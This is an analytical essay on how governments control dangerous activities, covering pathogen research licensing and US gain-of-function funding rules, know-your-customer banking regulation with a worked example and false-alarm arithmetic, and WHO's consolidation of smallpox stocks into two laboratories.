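Canada's Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, passed in 2009 and fully in force since 2015, requires anyone who works with a human pathogen in risk group 2 or above to have a licence from the Public Health Agency of Canada. The requirement applies to both public and private laboratories, whoever pays for the research, so it covers a company studying salmonella as well as a state laboratory studying Ebola.

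To get a licence for potentially dangerous research in Canada, an organisation must assess the risks and plan how to control them, from the design of a study to the publication of its results. Anderson-Samways and Acharya point out that this requirement covers newly engineered pathogens, which the American list misses. Canada also sets tighter rules for a list of especially dangerous agents. The list makes clear which agents those rules cover, while the licence requirement still applies to potentially dangerous research on agents that are not listed.

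Holding HIV or hepatitis B without a licence in a place like the Reedley laboratory would be an offence in Canada. A similar law in the United States would have given federal inspectors a clear responsibility once somebody found the laboratory, and prosecutors a more fitting charge. It might not have helped anyone find the laboratory, since a person willing to lie to regulators about medical tests might not apply for a licence either.

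The disadvantage of the Canadian rules is that they cover much routine work. Anderson-Samways and Acharya prefer the Canadian system, though they think it is probably far from perfect.

### Control through grants

Some of the most worrying research, known as gain-of-function research, makes a pathogen more dangerous than it is in nature. News emerged in 2011 that two teams, one in the Netherlands and one in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. Supporters thought such work would show which wild strains to watch for, while critics thought an accident could start a pandemic.

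The US government used its grants to control this research. In 2012 it began requiring reviews of "dual-use research of concern" on a short list of pathogens. The term means research that someone could readily misuse. In 2014 it paused funding for certain experiments on flu, SARS and MERS, and in 2017 it replaced the pause with a review of individual proposals. A 2024 policy merged and widened these rules. NIH had planned to apply it from 6 May 2025 (NIH 2025).

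President Trump signed an executive order on May 5, 2025. It paused federally funded research that could make a natural pathogen or toxin more dangerous to Americans and gave officials 120 days to write a new policy, according to *Dangerous Gain of Function (dGOF)*, the University of Minnesota's guide for its researchers. The new policy took more than 14 months. Agencies began terminating or suspending projects in the summer of 2025, according to NIH's *Implementation Update* (2025).

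The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026) replaced the 2024 policy and bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". The definition covers seven outcomes, including making a pathogen more harmful or transmissible, helping it resist drugs or vaccines, changing which species it can infect, and recreating an extinct one. Research falls under the ban if it could seriously harm society and it seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving one of these outcomes. The policy drops the short list of pathogens and applies to any biological agent. Purely computational work, including designing new agents on a computer, is exempt unless it involves a country or organisation on a list of concern.

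Research that only might produce one of the seven outcomes goes to a new review body, which should make a recommendation within 90 days. The agency funding the research then decides.

Scientists and their employers do much of the policing. The lead scientist has to state in writing whether a proposal meets the definition, and the review body may audit up to a quarter of the statements saying that a proposal does not. If dangerous results appear unexpectedly, the scientist must stop at once and report them within 24 hours. An institution that breaks the rules can lose its current grants and up to five years of future ones. The policy also makes compliance a condition of payment under the False Claims Act, which lets the government sue for three times its losses when someone obtains federal money dishonestly.

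It is unclear how much of this is working yet. The review body was due by 18 October 2026. The policy gives agencies 120 days to issue detailed guidance in one place and 180 in another. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) uses the 120-day deadline, which fell on 17 November. Projects that NIH has flagged remain paused until both the guidance and the review body are in place.

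NIH is also proposing to widen its ordinary biosafety rules, which currently cover genetic engineering. An August draft (NIH, 2026) would extend them to work with natural pathogens and toxins that endanger people. The rules would still apply only to institutions that take NIH money.

The government can use grants to control private laboratories that depend on its money. The Texas Biomedical Research Institute relies too heavily on NIH money to risk a five-year ban. Institutions that receive federal life-science money also have to check all their research against the definitions, whoever pays for it, and report any dangerous gain-of-function work each year. But the policy does not forbid them to do that work with private money, and laboratories with no federal funding are only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. Ignoring that advice may count against them if they later apply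 for a federal grant.

### An independent board and private money

Critics of the NIH have long argued that an agency should not judge the risks of research it wants to fund. The new review body only partly addresses this objection, because funding agencies set it up and can reject its recommendations.

The Risky Research Review Act would go further by creating an independent agency, the Life Sciences Research Security Board, with the power to decide whether other agencies may fund high-risk research. The Heritage Foundation's *Washington Must Protect Americans From Dangerous Biological Experiments* supports the bill and argues for a board free of agency bias and private financial interests. A Senate committee approved the bill by 11 votes to 2 on 30 July 2025, according to Herrin's *Senate Committee Advances Risky Research and Royalty Transparency Bills*. It went onto the Senate's calendar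 that September, and Congress Docket's legislative tracker, *Risky Research Review Act* (2025), showed no further movement by June 2026.

Even this board would have power only over federal funding. Congress would have to pass a different law to stop privately funded gain-of-function research. According to a footnote in the July 2026 policy, "additional statutory action is required". For now, the government has asked officials from several agencies to explore the options. In 2025, after the Reedley case, members of Congress from California, including Costa, introduced a bill to tighten federal oversight of private laboratories.

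### Control over know-how

Export controls also cover private research, but they restrict who may learn about it rather than whether it happens. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) describes two sets of rules. The Commerce Department controls proprietary information about producing pathogens such as Nipah virus or the 1918 flu. The State Department has stricter rules for biological agents designed or modified for military use.

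Sharing controlled information can count as an export even if it never leaves the United States. If an American scientist in Manhattan shares it with a Canadian in the same room, the law treats that as an export to Canada. Commerce Department rules allow many exchanges with citizens of allied countries without a licence, but the State Department requires permission for almost all such exchanges, and getting it can take a month or more.

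Both sets of rules exempt information that is already public, and the Commerce rules also exempt fundamental research, so university scientists who publish their work have much more freedom than companies that keep their methods secret. These exemptions make sense for open science, but they mean export controls do little about a dangerous result once a journal has published it.

These rules now affect AI companies, which hire biologists to test whether their models could help someone make a weapon. Many of the best experts are foreign. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that companies may respond to the delays the rules cause by using only American testers or by testing less. They want the government to exempt genuine safety tests. They also argue that the rules give companies a reason to test their models carefully, because a company could be liable if its model gave controlled information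 to foreign users.

### What the controls cost

Scientists have complained about the burden of the rules since they were new. Iowa State University destroyed its decades-old anthrax collection in October 2001 rather than keep guarding it, and researchers lost strains they might have wanted to compare with those in the anthrax letters. The university did this before the 2002 act, so the act's paperwork was not the cause, but the case shows how readily an institution may give up a collection that has become a liability. In his 2010 order, reproduced by CustomsMobile, Obama acknowledged that the cost and complexity of compliance could discourage legitimate research.

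The number of registered bodies fell from about 300 in 2016 to 230 in 2024. This fits the scientists' complaint that the rules drive people out of the field. Supporters of strict rules would welcome the fall, though, if the laboratories that left had been keeping dangerous samples they did not need. Anderson-Samways and Acharya found only limited and mixed evidence that the rules on bioengineering had held back defences against biological attack.

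The downside of the 2025 order is easier to see. It paused 40 projects, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site 虎嗅网. Tuberculosis is unlikely to cause the next pandemic because it spreads slowly and doctors can treat it. The pause also halted some antibody research.

Microbiologists fear that the permanent policy will do similar damage. The American Society for Microbiology said that it would impede the country's ability to respond to outbreaks. Allen Segal, the society's chief strategy officer, said in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* that the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to scare people away from infectious-disease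 research altogether.

Some supporters of tighter regulation also object to the policy's wording, which makes this objection harder to dismiss. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for stricter rules, said the policy could turn out too lax or too strict, according to the article on 虎嗅网. The outcome depends largely on how reviewers interpret phrases such as "substantial risk" and "significant negative societal consequences". Scientists often cannot predict what a mutation will do, which is partly why they run the experiment.

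Supporters of stricter rules reply that the research is not worth the danger. When Trump signed the order, NIH director Jay Bhattacharya said that such work does not protect people from pandemics and could start one by accident. A few months later, Reason (2025) reported signs that the NIH was still funding risky virology, which suggested to critics that the agency could not police itself. The government argues in ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* that the policy replaces several complex and subjective standards with one clear one, and still allows the development of essential medical products.

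The two sides disagree mainly about whether gain-of-function experiments teach scientists anything they could not learn more safely. The tuberculosis projects do not settle this question, but they show that officials who want to stop a few dangerous experiments can easily stop many ordinary ones too.

### Who controls pathogen research?

In the United States, the answers to the five control questions depend on the pathogen and on who is paying.

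| Question | Select agents, whoever pays | Other pathogens, federal money | Other pathogens, private money only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns it? | The laboratory's owner, public or private | The laboratory's owner, public or private | The laboratory's owner |
| Who may use it? | Registered laboratories and staff who pass FBI checks | Whomever the laboratory chooses, within the terms of the grant | Whomever the laboratory chooses |
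| Who inspects it? | The CDC and APHIS | Mostly the institution itself, with some federal audits | No federal pathogen programme |
| Who can stop it? | The CDC or APHIS, by suspending registration | The funding agency can stop the money | The owner, or officials who find a breach of some other law |
| Who decides what it is used for? | The laboratory and its funders, except for restricted experiments | The laboratory and the agency, with seven outcomes off limits | The laboratory and its funders |

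Export controls and the criminal ban on biological weapons apply to all three kinds of work.

Research on select agents passes the test for the weak version of the claim, because the government decides who may work with them and can stop the work over the owner's objection. Federal grants give it less power, since a scientist who loses a grant may be able to continue with private money. Privately funded work on unlisted pathogens fails the test in the United States but would mostly pass it in Canada, where the government can refuse or withdraw a private laboratory's licence.

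## Have know-your-customer rules brought banks under state control?

Federal inspectors go into laboratories to see how staff handle anthrax, but know-your-customer (KYC) rules require banks to monitor their customers themselves. The main aim is to stop money laundering, which is disguising the proceeds of crime as honest income. Banks pay for the work, and regulators punish them if they do it badly.

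How much control this gives the government depends on how much the law dictates and how much it leaves to the bank.

### Following one customer through a bank

A woman in New Jersey owns 60% of a small company that imports furniture from Turkey, and her brother owns the other 40%. She asks a bank to open an account for the company.

The bank starts by checking that the company exists. A federal regulation, *Customer identification program requirements for banks*, requires it to get the company's name, address and taxpayer number before opening the account, and to verify the company's identity within a reasonable time. The bank can choose how to do this, such as by asking for the certificate of incorporation or checking a database, as long as its procedures give it a "reasonable belief" that it knows who the customer is. It also decides how much doubt is enough to refuse or close an account,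 though it must have written procedures for doing so.

Criminals can hide behind companies, so the bank must then identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control the business. The rule covers anyone who owns at least 25% and one person who runs the company, which here means both the woman and her brother. The bank needs each person's name, address, date of birth and Social Security number or equivalent, according to the law firm Troutman (2026). It may also ask about smaller shareholders. Until February 2026, the bank had to repeat these checks whenever the company opened another account. It now has to do so only if new facts cast doubt on the earlier answers or its own procedures require it, according to Orrick's *FinCEN grants ‘exceptive relief’ from certain customer due diligence requirements* (2026).

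The bank next rates the customer's risk. A 2016 rule, printed in the Code of Federal Regulations (2018), requires the bank to understand what the customer wants the account for and to draw up a risk profile. The bank designs the rating system, so one bank might consider a furniture importer routine, while another might worry that importers can disguise payments by inflating invoices.

The bank has much less freedom over sanctions. It must not deal with anyone on the main list kept by the Office of Foreign Assets Control, part of the US Treasury. If the woman were on that list, the bank would have to freeze the company's money, because she owns more than half of it, however honest the furniture business was. The bank still chooses its screening software and decides how similar two names must be before an employee takes a look. This duty is legally separate from the identity check, and FinCEN's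 *Interagency Interpretive Guidance on Customer Identification* warns banks that meeting one does not satisfy the other. (FinCEN, the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network, is the Treasury bureau that runs most of the system.)

Once the account is open, the bank has to monitor it. If the company pays in more than $10,000 in cash in a day, the bank must normally report it, even if nothing looks wrong. For everything else, the bank decides what should trigger an alert. In its guidance, the credit union regulator NCUA (2025) says the amount of monitoring should match the institution's level of risk.

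Suppose that, eight months later, the company makes six cash deposits of about $9,500 in two weeks. Splitting up deposits to avoid the cash report is a crime, but the company may have held a clearance sale. A bank employee has to decide which explanation is more likely. Another rule in the eCFR, *Reports by banks of suspicious transactions*, requires the bank to file a suspicious activity report when at least $5,000 is involved and the bank has reason to suspect a crime, an attempt to evade the reporting rules, or a transaction with no apparent lawful purpose. The bank normally has 30 days to file, or 60 if it has not identified a suspect.

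The employee has good reason to file a report when in doubt. Regulators can punish a bank for missing a suspicious transaction, while the law protects it from lawsuits over reports about innocent customers.

The bank may not tell the woman that it has filed a report, even if she asks or her lawyer subpoenas it, but it can ask her where the cash came from. In September 2026, FinCEN and four bank regulators issued the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), which clarified what banks may say. According to Morrison Foerster's *The Anti-Money Laundering Quarterly* (2026), a bank can, for example, tell a customer that it is closing an account because of suspected fraud, as long as it does not reveal that a report exists.

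Finally, the bank decides whether to keep the customer. Filing a report does not oblige it to close the account. But a small importer may bring the bank only a few hundred dollars a year, and another investigation could cost more, so closing the account is often the cheapest choice.

Mistakes can badly hurt customers. Maryland Today's *Banks’ Efforts to Curb Money Laundering Fail Abysmally, Says UMD Criminologist* describes Alida, a retiree whose bank closed her account after someone deposited a suspicious $10,000 cheque in her name. She lost access to her Social Security payments, and no other bank in Maryland would take her. Alida was a victim of identity theft, but clearing up the case took 16 months. The bank, rather than the government, made the decision that harmed her most, and it never explained itself.

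### From cash reports to customer profiles

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, mainly because it worried that Americans were hiding money in secret foreign accounts. The act made banks keep records that investigators might need, and the Treasury used it to require reports of cash transactions above $10,000, then worth more than $80,000 in today's money. The government has never raised the threshold, so inflation alone has made banks report far more ordinary transactions.

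In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court ruled by seven votes to two that the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, gives customers no right to object when the government subpoenas their bank records. Federal agents who suspected Mitch Miller of making untaxed whiskey had subpoenaed his cheques and deposit slips from two banks, which did not tell him. The majority rejected Miller's challenge because the records belonged to the banks and he had taken the risk that the banks would pass on what he told them. Justice William Brennan dissented, arguing that nobody can take part in modern economic life without a bank account, so customers hardly hand over the information by choice.

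Congress limited the effect of the *Miller* ruling in 1978. Federal agencies seeking a customer's bank records must now usually tell the customer and give them a chance to object, but this protection does not cover suspicious activity reports. In 2018 the Supreme Court required a warrant for long-term records of a mobile phone's location, but left *Miller* in place for bank records.

For the first two decades the rules mostly covered transactions, particularly large cash ones. Congress made money laundering a crime in 1986. In 1992 it authorized the Treasury to require reports of suspicious activity, protected banks that filed them and forbade banks to tip off the customer. In 1996 a FinCEN rule created a single form and database for the reports.

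In December 1998 the federal bank regulators proposed going further, with a rule called "Know Your Customer". It would have made banks find out where each customer's money came from, work out what transactions to expect and watch for anything unusual. Libertarian groups ran an early internet campaign against it. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, one of the regulators, received about 250,000 comments, nearly all hostile. The regulators withdrew the proposal in March 1999.

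Two and a half years later, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act. It required banks to verify their customers' identities, starting with new accounts in October 2003, according to the FDIC. The 2016 rule on beneficial owners added customer risk profiles and continuous monitoring. Banks had to comply by 2018, and by then much of what the public had rejected in 1999 was law.

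Controls on pathogens grew in a similar way, with one large step after the attacks of 2001. Banking shows that mass opposition can stop a new control, though perhaps only temporarily. The 2016 rule drew much less public attention than the 1998 proposal, perhaps because customers were already used to showing identification.

### How the model spread abroad

In 1989 the G7, a group of seven large rich democracies, set up the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) to coordinate action against money laundering. The following year FATF published 40 recommendations, under which countries should make laundering a crime and require banks to identify customers and report suspicions. RUSI's *Deep Impact?* explains that governments have to implement these standards through their own laws.

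FATF's power comes from inspections and publicity; it is not a treaty organisation and cannot fine anyone. Teams of experts from other countries assess each government's laws and how well they work. FATF then puts countries with serious weaknesses on a public "grey list" and those with the worst failings on a blacklist. Foreign banks treat customers and banks from a listed country as riskier, which makes trade and borrowing harder. Monaco and the Democratic Republic of Congo have both been on the grey list.

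This gives poor countries a strong reason to copy rules that rich countries designed. Global Anticorruption Blog's *Are Money Laundering Laws of Any Value?* (2025) gives the example of South Sudan, which has struggled to get international finance and has lost some development aid because it cannot meet the standards. The United States pushed hard for the system but has not adopted all of it. For example, it has largely exempted lawyers from the duties it imposes on banks.

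Global Anticorruption Blog's *The Forgotten History of Anti-Money Laundering Law* (2025) argues that some kind of customer checks and reporting was almost inevitable after the scandals of the period, but that the emphasis on *suspicious* transactions was a historical accident. FATF could instead have asked banks to report all international transfers, or all transactions of a certain kind in a high-risk area. Banks would then have had to judge their customers less, and the government would have had to do more of the analysis.

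### How many reports investigators use

American banks and other businesses filed 4.8 million suspicious activity reports in the year to September 2025, up from 4.3 million three years earlier, according to FinCEN's *Year in Review for Fiscal Year 2025* (2026). They also filed 21.5 million reports of large cash transactions. About 335,000 businesses and other filers, including casinos, money-transfer shops and stockbrokers, file reports of some kind. Banks and credit unions file a little over half of the suspicious activity reports, according to Forvis Mazars' *Suspicious Activity Report (SAR) Filings Hit Record in 2025* (2026).

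Government agencies searched this database 63.9 million times in the year, and 61.4 million of those searches came through agencies that have connected the data to their own systems.

It is harder to tell how many of the reports are useful. In almost 89% of the cases that criminal investigators at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) opened in 2025, the main suspect appeared in at least one filing, but only 11.7% of cases began with one. So the reports usually help investigators with suspects they have already found. This help can matter a great deal, because a report may lead to a hidden account or an unknown accomplice.

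The FBI's figures suggest that investigators need only a small fraction of the reports. Suspects in the five FBI programmes that FinCEN lists, which range from terrorism to public corruption, appeared in about 20,000 suspicious activity reports in 2025, equal to about 0.4% of the number filed. Investigators must use a larger share than that, since hundreds of other agencies also have access. In a 2018 survey by the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large American banks, the typical bank heard back from law enforcement on 4% of its reports. That figure is probably too low as well, because banks have an interest in showing that the work is wasteful and investigators can use a report without contacting the bank.

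### Why most alerts are false

Even good screening produces mostly false alarms if the crime is rare. If a bank has one million customers and 100 of them are laundering money, software that catches 90% of the launderers and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else will flag 90 launderers and 9,999 innocent customers.

The software flags 90 launderers. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 honest customers, which is 9,999 people. Of the 10,089 customers it flags, fewer than one in 100 is a launderer.

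Better software helps less than one might expect. If the bank cuts its error rate among honest customers to 0.1%, it still flags about 1,000 of them along with the 90 launderers, so about 11 in every 12 flagged customers are innocent.

Banks therefore have staff review the alerts before filing a report. If the reviewers clear 95% of the innocent customers in the original example and mistakenly clear 10% of the launderers, the bank pays for more than 10,000 reviews and reports 81 launderers and about 500 innocent customers. The police get a much better list, though six in seven people on it are innocent.

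These figures are made up, and nobody knows the real number of launderers. But the arithmetic shows why a bank can work hard and still send the government millions of useless reports, and why closing accounts on suspicion alone will mostly hurt innocent people.

### Do the rules stop money laundering?

The best-known estimate, from Pol's *Anti-money laundering* (2020), is that the rules have less than a 0.1% impact on criminal finances. According to figures quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Money Laundering Fraud* (2021), authorities intercept about $3 billion of an estimated $3 trillion in criminal money each year, while compliance costs businesses more than $300 billion. On those figures, businesses spend at least $100 for every dollar that authorities intercept.

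All three figures are uncertain. The total amount of dirty money is a guess, because criminals hide it. Public Accountant's *How effective is AML regulation at reducing money laundering?* traces the most quoted estimate, that laundering amounts to 2% to 5% of the world economy, to the International Monetary Fund in 1998. Many countries keep poor records of what they seize. Estimates of compliance costs rely heavily on surveys, and may include checks that banks would do anyway to avoid lending to fraudsters. Pol acknowledged that the data were poorly validated and that the findings could not be definitive.

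The system would probably still do badly on this measure with better data. If the world economy is worth a little under $120 trillion, then 2% to 5% of it is between about $2 trillion and $6 trillion, and $3 billion is only 0.05% to 0.15% of that. Even if governments recovered ten times as much as Pol thought, criminals would keep around 99%. The United Nations Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC, 2011) also put the share of illicit money that authorities seize or freeze at less than 1%.

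A more serious objection is that seized money is the wrong way to judge the rules. They may deter some crimes and help to convict people whose money is long gone.

If the rules deterred laundering by making it riskier, however, we would expect launderers to charge more or criminals to find laundering harder. *How Well Does the Money Laundering Control System Work?* (Nazzari and Reuter, 2025) reviewed the research and found no evidence of either, and no evidence that laundering is declining. It did find that the system helps to enforce the law against criminal enterprises. FATF also found that countries with strong compliance did not necessarily see less illegal activity, according to The Regulatory Review's *Are Anti-Money Laundering Regulations Effective and Worth the Cost?* (2026).

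The rules are therefore much better at supplying evidence than at stopping dirty money. It is doubtful that this is worth hundreds of billions of dollars a year, but nobody has reliably estimated how much crime there would be if banks stopped checking their customers.

### What happened at TD Bank

Laundering can be profitable for a bank, which collects fees and deposits from criminals as it does from anyone else. In October 2024 the American arm of TD Bank, a large Canadian bank, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money. It agreed to pay more than $3 billion to the Justice Department and several regulators.

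According to the Justice Department, TD's automated system failed to monitor 92% of the value of its transactions over more than six years. Three laundering networks moved about $670 million through its accounts. One of their operators gave bank employees more than $57,000 in gift cards and dumped piles of cash on the counter. Some staff openly doubted that the money was legal. Senior managers held down the compliance budget while the bank's profits grew.

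Besides the fine, regulators banned the American business from growing past its existing size, about $434 billion in assets, and installed outside monitors. A cap on growth may hurt more than a fine, because it lasts until the regulators are satisfied and competitors can take customers in the meantime.

TD was unusual mainly because it pleaded guilty. Regulators have fined virtually every large American and western European bank for breaking these rules, according to Global Anticorruption Blog. The blog also cites research finding that fines don't lower banks' share prices and may raise them. Investors may be relieved that the case is over, or may think the fine is small compared with the profits.

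### Are banks police or private businesses?

Critics say the rules have turned banks into unpaid police. Nazzari and Reuter call the arrangement "third-party policing", because governments have delegated enforcement of a law to private companies. Marginal Revolution objects that banks have to spy on their customers. Officials use similar language, though they mean it as praise. In November 2026 Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described financial institutions as "on the front lines" against criminal organisations and cartels (Newsroom America, *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Strengthen Customer Due Diligence Requirements*, 2026).

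A provision of the USA PATRIOT Act even lets law enforcement agencies direct a search by asking thousands of institutions at once whether they hold accounts for a named suspect. According to FinCEN, agencies made 1,065 such requests about 6,883 people and businesses in 2025 and received 64,259 positive answers.

Judge and Kashyap (2024) point out in *Anti-Money Laundering* that the system affects everyone who uses financial services, can limit access to them and can impinge on civil liberties in ways people do not see. Alida's case shows that these effects are hard to correct because a bank can usually close an account without giving a reason, whereas a citizen can challenge a police officer in court.

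Critics also say that officials can press banks to drop customers who have broken no law. In 2013 the Justice Department began Operation Choke Point, which investigated banks that processed payments for allegedly fraudulent businesses. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had published a list of trades it associated with higher risk, which included lawful businesses such as payday lenders and gun shops alongside Ponzi schemes. Payday lenders said their banks had dropped them as a result. The corporation withdrew the list in 2014, and the Justice Department ended the operation in 2017.

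The Supreme Court put some limit on this in 2024. The National Rifle Association had accused New York's chief financial regulator of threatening insurers and banks with enforcement to make them cut ties with it. All nine justices agreed that, if this was true, the regulator had violated the First Amendment, which protects free speech. The ruling helps only customers who can show that officials made a threat, and regulators often don't need to make one, because a bank that depends on an examiner's good opinion may well act on a hint.

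Defenders of the system reply that a bank is still a private business. It has shareholders, sets its own interest rates and fees, and makes most of its own lending decisions. It can turn away a customer the government doesn't object to, or keep one it has reported to the authorities several times. The rules require a bank to have a policy on risk, but the bank writes most of that policy itself.

Banks also have political power. In the spring of 2026 the Trump administration considered making them collect every customer's citizenship status. After months of lobbying, the banks got an order that offered guidance instead, according to an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News. The law firm Mayer Brown (2026) explains that the order, signed in May, lets banks ask about immigration status when there are other signs of risk but does not require them to ask everybody.

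This was only a partial victory for the banks. Morgan Lewis' *New Executive Order Pressures Lenders to Account for Citizenship Status* (2026) describes the order as an attempt to draw the banking system further into immigration enforcement. The Treasury then issued guidance telling banks to treat individual taxpayer identification numbers as a possible sign of risk, according to Bloomberg Law's *Trump Bank Citizenship EO Muddies Noncitizen Lending* (2026). The IRS issues these numbers to people who cannot get a Social Security number. In November FinCEN proposed barring banks from accepting the numbers when identifying a company's beneficial owners, as ABA Banking Journal's *FinCEN proposes revised customer due diligence rule* (2026) reported.

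Both sides are partly right. Banks have a great deal of freedom over individual customers, as the defenders say, but they use it knowing that a regulator may later decide they were too lenient. The government can also change what banks look for without passing a new law. With a few pages of guidance, it can extend a system built to catch drug traffickers to look for undocumented immigrants.

### The retreat of 2025 and 2026

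The Trump administration has nevertheless removed several of the rules. The biggest change was to the Corporate Transparency Act, which Congress passed in 2021 to stop criminals from hiding behind shell companies. It required most small companies to report their beneficial owners directly to FinCEN. FinCEN exempted American companies in March 2025, little more than a year after the first reports came in. In August 2026 it made the exemption permanent and said it would delete the information Americans had already supplied, according to U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026). Only some foreign companies registered in the United States still have to report, and only about owners who are not American.

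Twenty states and the District of Columbia sued in October, arguing that FinCEN has in effect rewritten the act by exempting nearly everyone Congress meant it to cover (Sidley, *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*).

Despite the exemption, banks must still identify the owners of their business customers, according to Morrison Foerster's *FinCEN Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements for U.S. Companies*. The government has given up its own register, so it will depend more on information that banks collect.

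Trump had addressed account closures a year earlier in his August 2025 order, "Guaranteeing Fair Banking for All Americans". It directed regulators to stop criticising banks for "reputation risk", the danger that an unpopular customer will give a bank a bad name. It also directed them to look for banks that had turned customers away because of their politics, religion or lawful business, and to punish those banks where appropriate. The order makes it harder for officials to push banks into dropping customers such as gun shops, but it also gives officials more say over whom a bank may refuse.

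In April 2026 the Treasury proposed a broader reform that would give banks more discretion to focus on their riskiest customers (FinCEN (2026)). According to the law firm Pillsbury, a bank with an established programme would face serious action only for significant or systemic failures, and other regulators would have to give FinCEN 30 days' notice before taking such action. The accountancy firm BDO reports that the public could comment until June, but that FinCEN has not set a date for the final rule. Law360's *FinCEN Scraps Unpopular Cross-Border Recordkeeping Plan* reported that FinCEN also dropped a 2020 plan to collect details of much smaller international payments.

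Regulators still punish firms that break the rules. In August 2026 FinCEN fined UBS Financial Services $125 million, its largest penalty against a stockbroker under the Bank Secrecy Act. Some duties are also getting heavier in places the administration cares about. Money-transfer businesses in parts of Texas and New Mexico near the Mexican border must report cash transactions of as little as $1,000.

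Together, the changes reduce paperwork but leave the government with most of its power. The administration has relaxed general duties on companies and banks while telling them to look harder for cartels, fraud and people without permission to work. Congress has left the Bank Secrecy Act in place, so a later president could tighten most of the rules again.

### Who controls a bank?

Private shareholders own most American banks, and know-your-customer rules have not changed that. Governments have usually bought stakes in banks to rescue them from failure rather than to police their customers.

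A bank chooses its own customers, but it cannot accept anyone who refuses to give a name or who is on the main sanctions list. The government can therefore veto customers, but it does not approve them one by one, as it does the people who work with select agents.

Government examiners inspect banks, which in turn inspect their customers. In pathogen research, by contrast, federal officials inspect the laboratory and run the background checks themselves.

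A bank can close an account, and the government can freeze one. Regulators can also stop a bank from growing, as they did with TD, or revoke its charter, the licence it needs to operate.

Customers mostly decide how to use their accounts, and banks decide what to do with the deposits. The government forbids certain uses and tells banks which crimes to look for.

These powers are not soft nationalisation, because KYC duties fall on hundreds of thousands of businesses rather than a few, and banks still make most of their important decisions alone. The rules also do not support the strong version of the claim, in which the state ends up owning dangerous technologies. They have grown for most of the time since 1970, but concern about money laundering has not led the United States to take ownership of a bank.

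Banking meets the test for the weak version, because the government can bar a customer and shut a bank over its owner's objection. But the government would have most of that power without KYC rules. Sanctions law lets it bar named people, and banks needed charters long before they had to watch for money laundering. KYC rules mainly give the government information about customers, which banks collect at their own expense.

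## When have governments taken ownership outright?

The smallpox virus and the atomic bomb are the best evidence that danger leads to state ownership. The United States has also taken over railways, coal mines, a department store chain and an insurance company, but mostly because of wars, strikes and bankruptcies. American governments have regulated private laboratories and banks for decades without nationalising them for being dangerous.

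### How smallpox ended up in two laboratories

Smallpox killed about 30% of the people who caught it. A vaccination campaign led by WHO wiped out the disease in nature, and the last natural outbreak ended in Somalia in 1977. After that, the virus survived only in laboratories.

WHO had begun asking governments and 823 virus laboratories in 1975 which laboratories had the smallpox virus. According to the chapter *Potential Sources for a Return of Smallpox* in its official history, WHO counted 74, plus one in Beijing that it learned about separately. The true number was higher, because some virologists who had honestly said they had no samples later found some. Laboratories usually kept the virus to compare it with samples from patients who might have smallpox.

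WHO asked the laboratories to destroy their samples or send them to its partner centres in Atlanta and Moscow. Fifty-seven laboratories had agreed by July 1977.

In August 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school in England, fell ill with smallpox that had escaped from a laboratory there. She died on 11 September and is the last person known to have died of the disease, according to *Cases of high consequence infectious diseases identified in the UK, 1962–2023*. Her mother also caught it but survived. Henry Bedson, the professor who ran the laboratory, killed himself. Mortimer (2018), reviewing a book about the outbreak, describes a small, underfunded research group in inadequate rooms, doing work it should already have abandoned.

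The number of laboratories with the smallpox virus fell from 18 at the end of 1977 to seven at the end of 1979. Britain sent its collection to the United States in 1982, and South Africa destroyed its own in 1983, according to Chatham House's *Smallpox* (2011). That left the CDC in Atlanta and a state institute in Moscow.

Eradication probably did more than the Birmingham outbreak to persuade laboratories to give up the smallpox virus. About three-quarters of them had agreed to do so before Parker fell ill, and a laboratory that no longer expected to see a smallpox patient had little reason to keep samples for comparison. According to WHO's history, though, the outbreak had a dramatic effect on the directors of several European laboratories.

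Smallpox therefore only partly supports the strong version. Fear of the virus did concentrate it in government hands, but no government seized anything, and the laboratories gave up something they could not sell. Tucker explains in *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* that WHO could not check whether the laboratories had told the truth, so the process relied on good faith.

It is unclear who owns the virus. In 2007 WHO surveyed countries that had sent samples to the two laboratories. Seven replied, and one said it still owned what it had sent. Some people who want the virus destroyed argue that the American and Russian governments hold it in trust for the rest of the world.

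### What WHO can and cannot control

Scientists may work with live smallpox virus only at the two laboratories, and WHO must approve each project. Its advisory committee assessed ten ongoing projects in 2018, according to WHO's *Smallpox eradication* (2019).

WHO must also inspect both laboratories every two years. WHO (2018) describes a five-day visit to Atlanta in May 2017. A team of international experts checked the building, the freezers and the paperwork, while two representatives of the Russian laboratory observed. The team graded each problem from Priority 1, where an improvement is advisable, to Priority 3, where the laboratory must act immediately. It found no Priority 3 problems. One Priority 2 problem was that trainers had not consistently signed staff training records.

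WHO times these visits for the annual maintenance shutdown, after staff have decontaminated the laboratory, so that inspectors can enter areas that are otherwise hard to reach. But this means they do not see anyone handling the virus. In 2017 the team watched archived video of one transfer of material instead.

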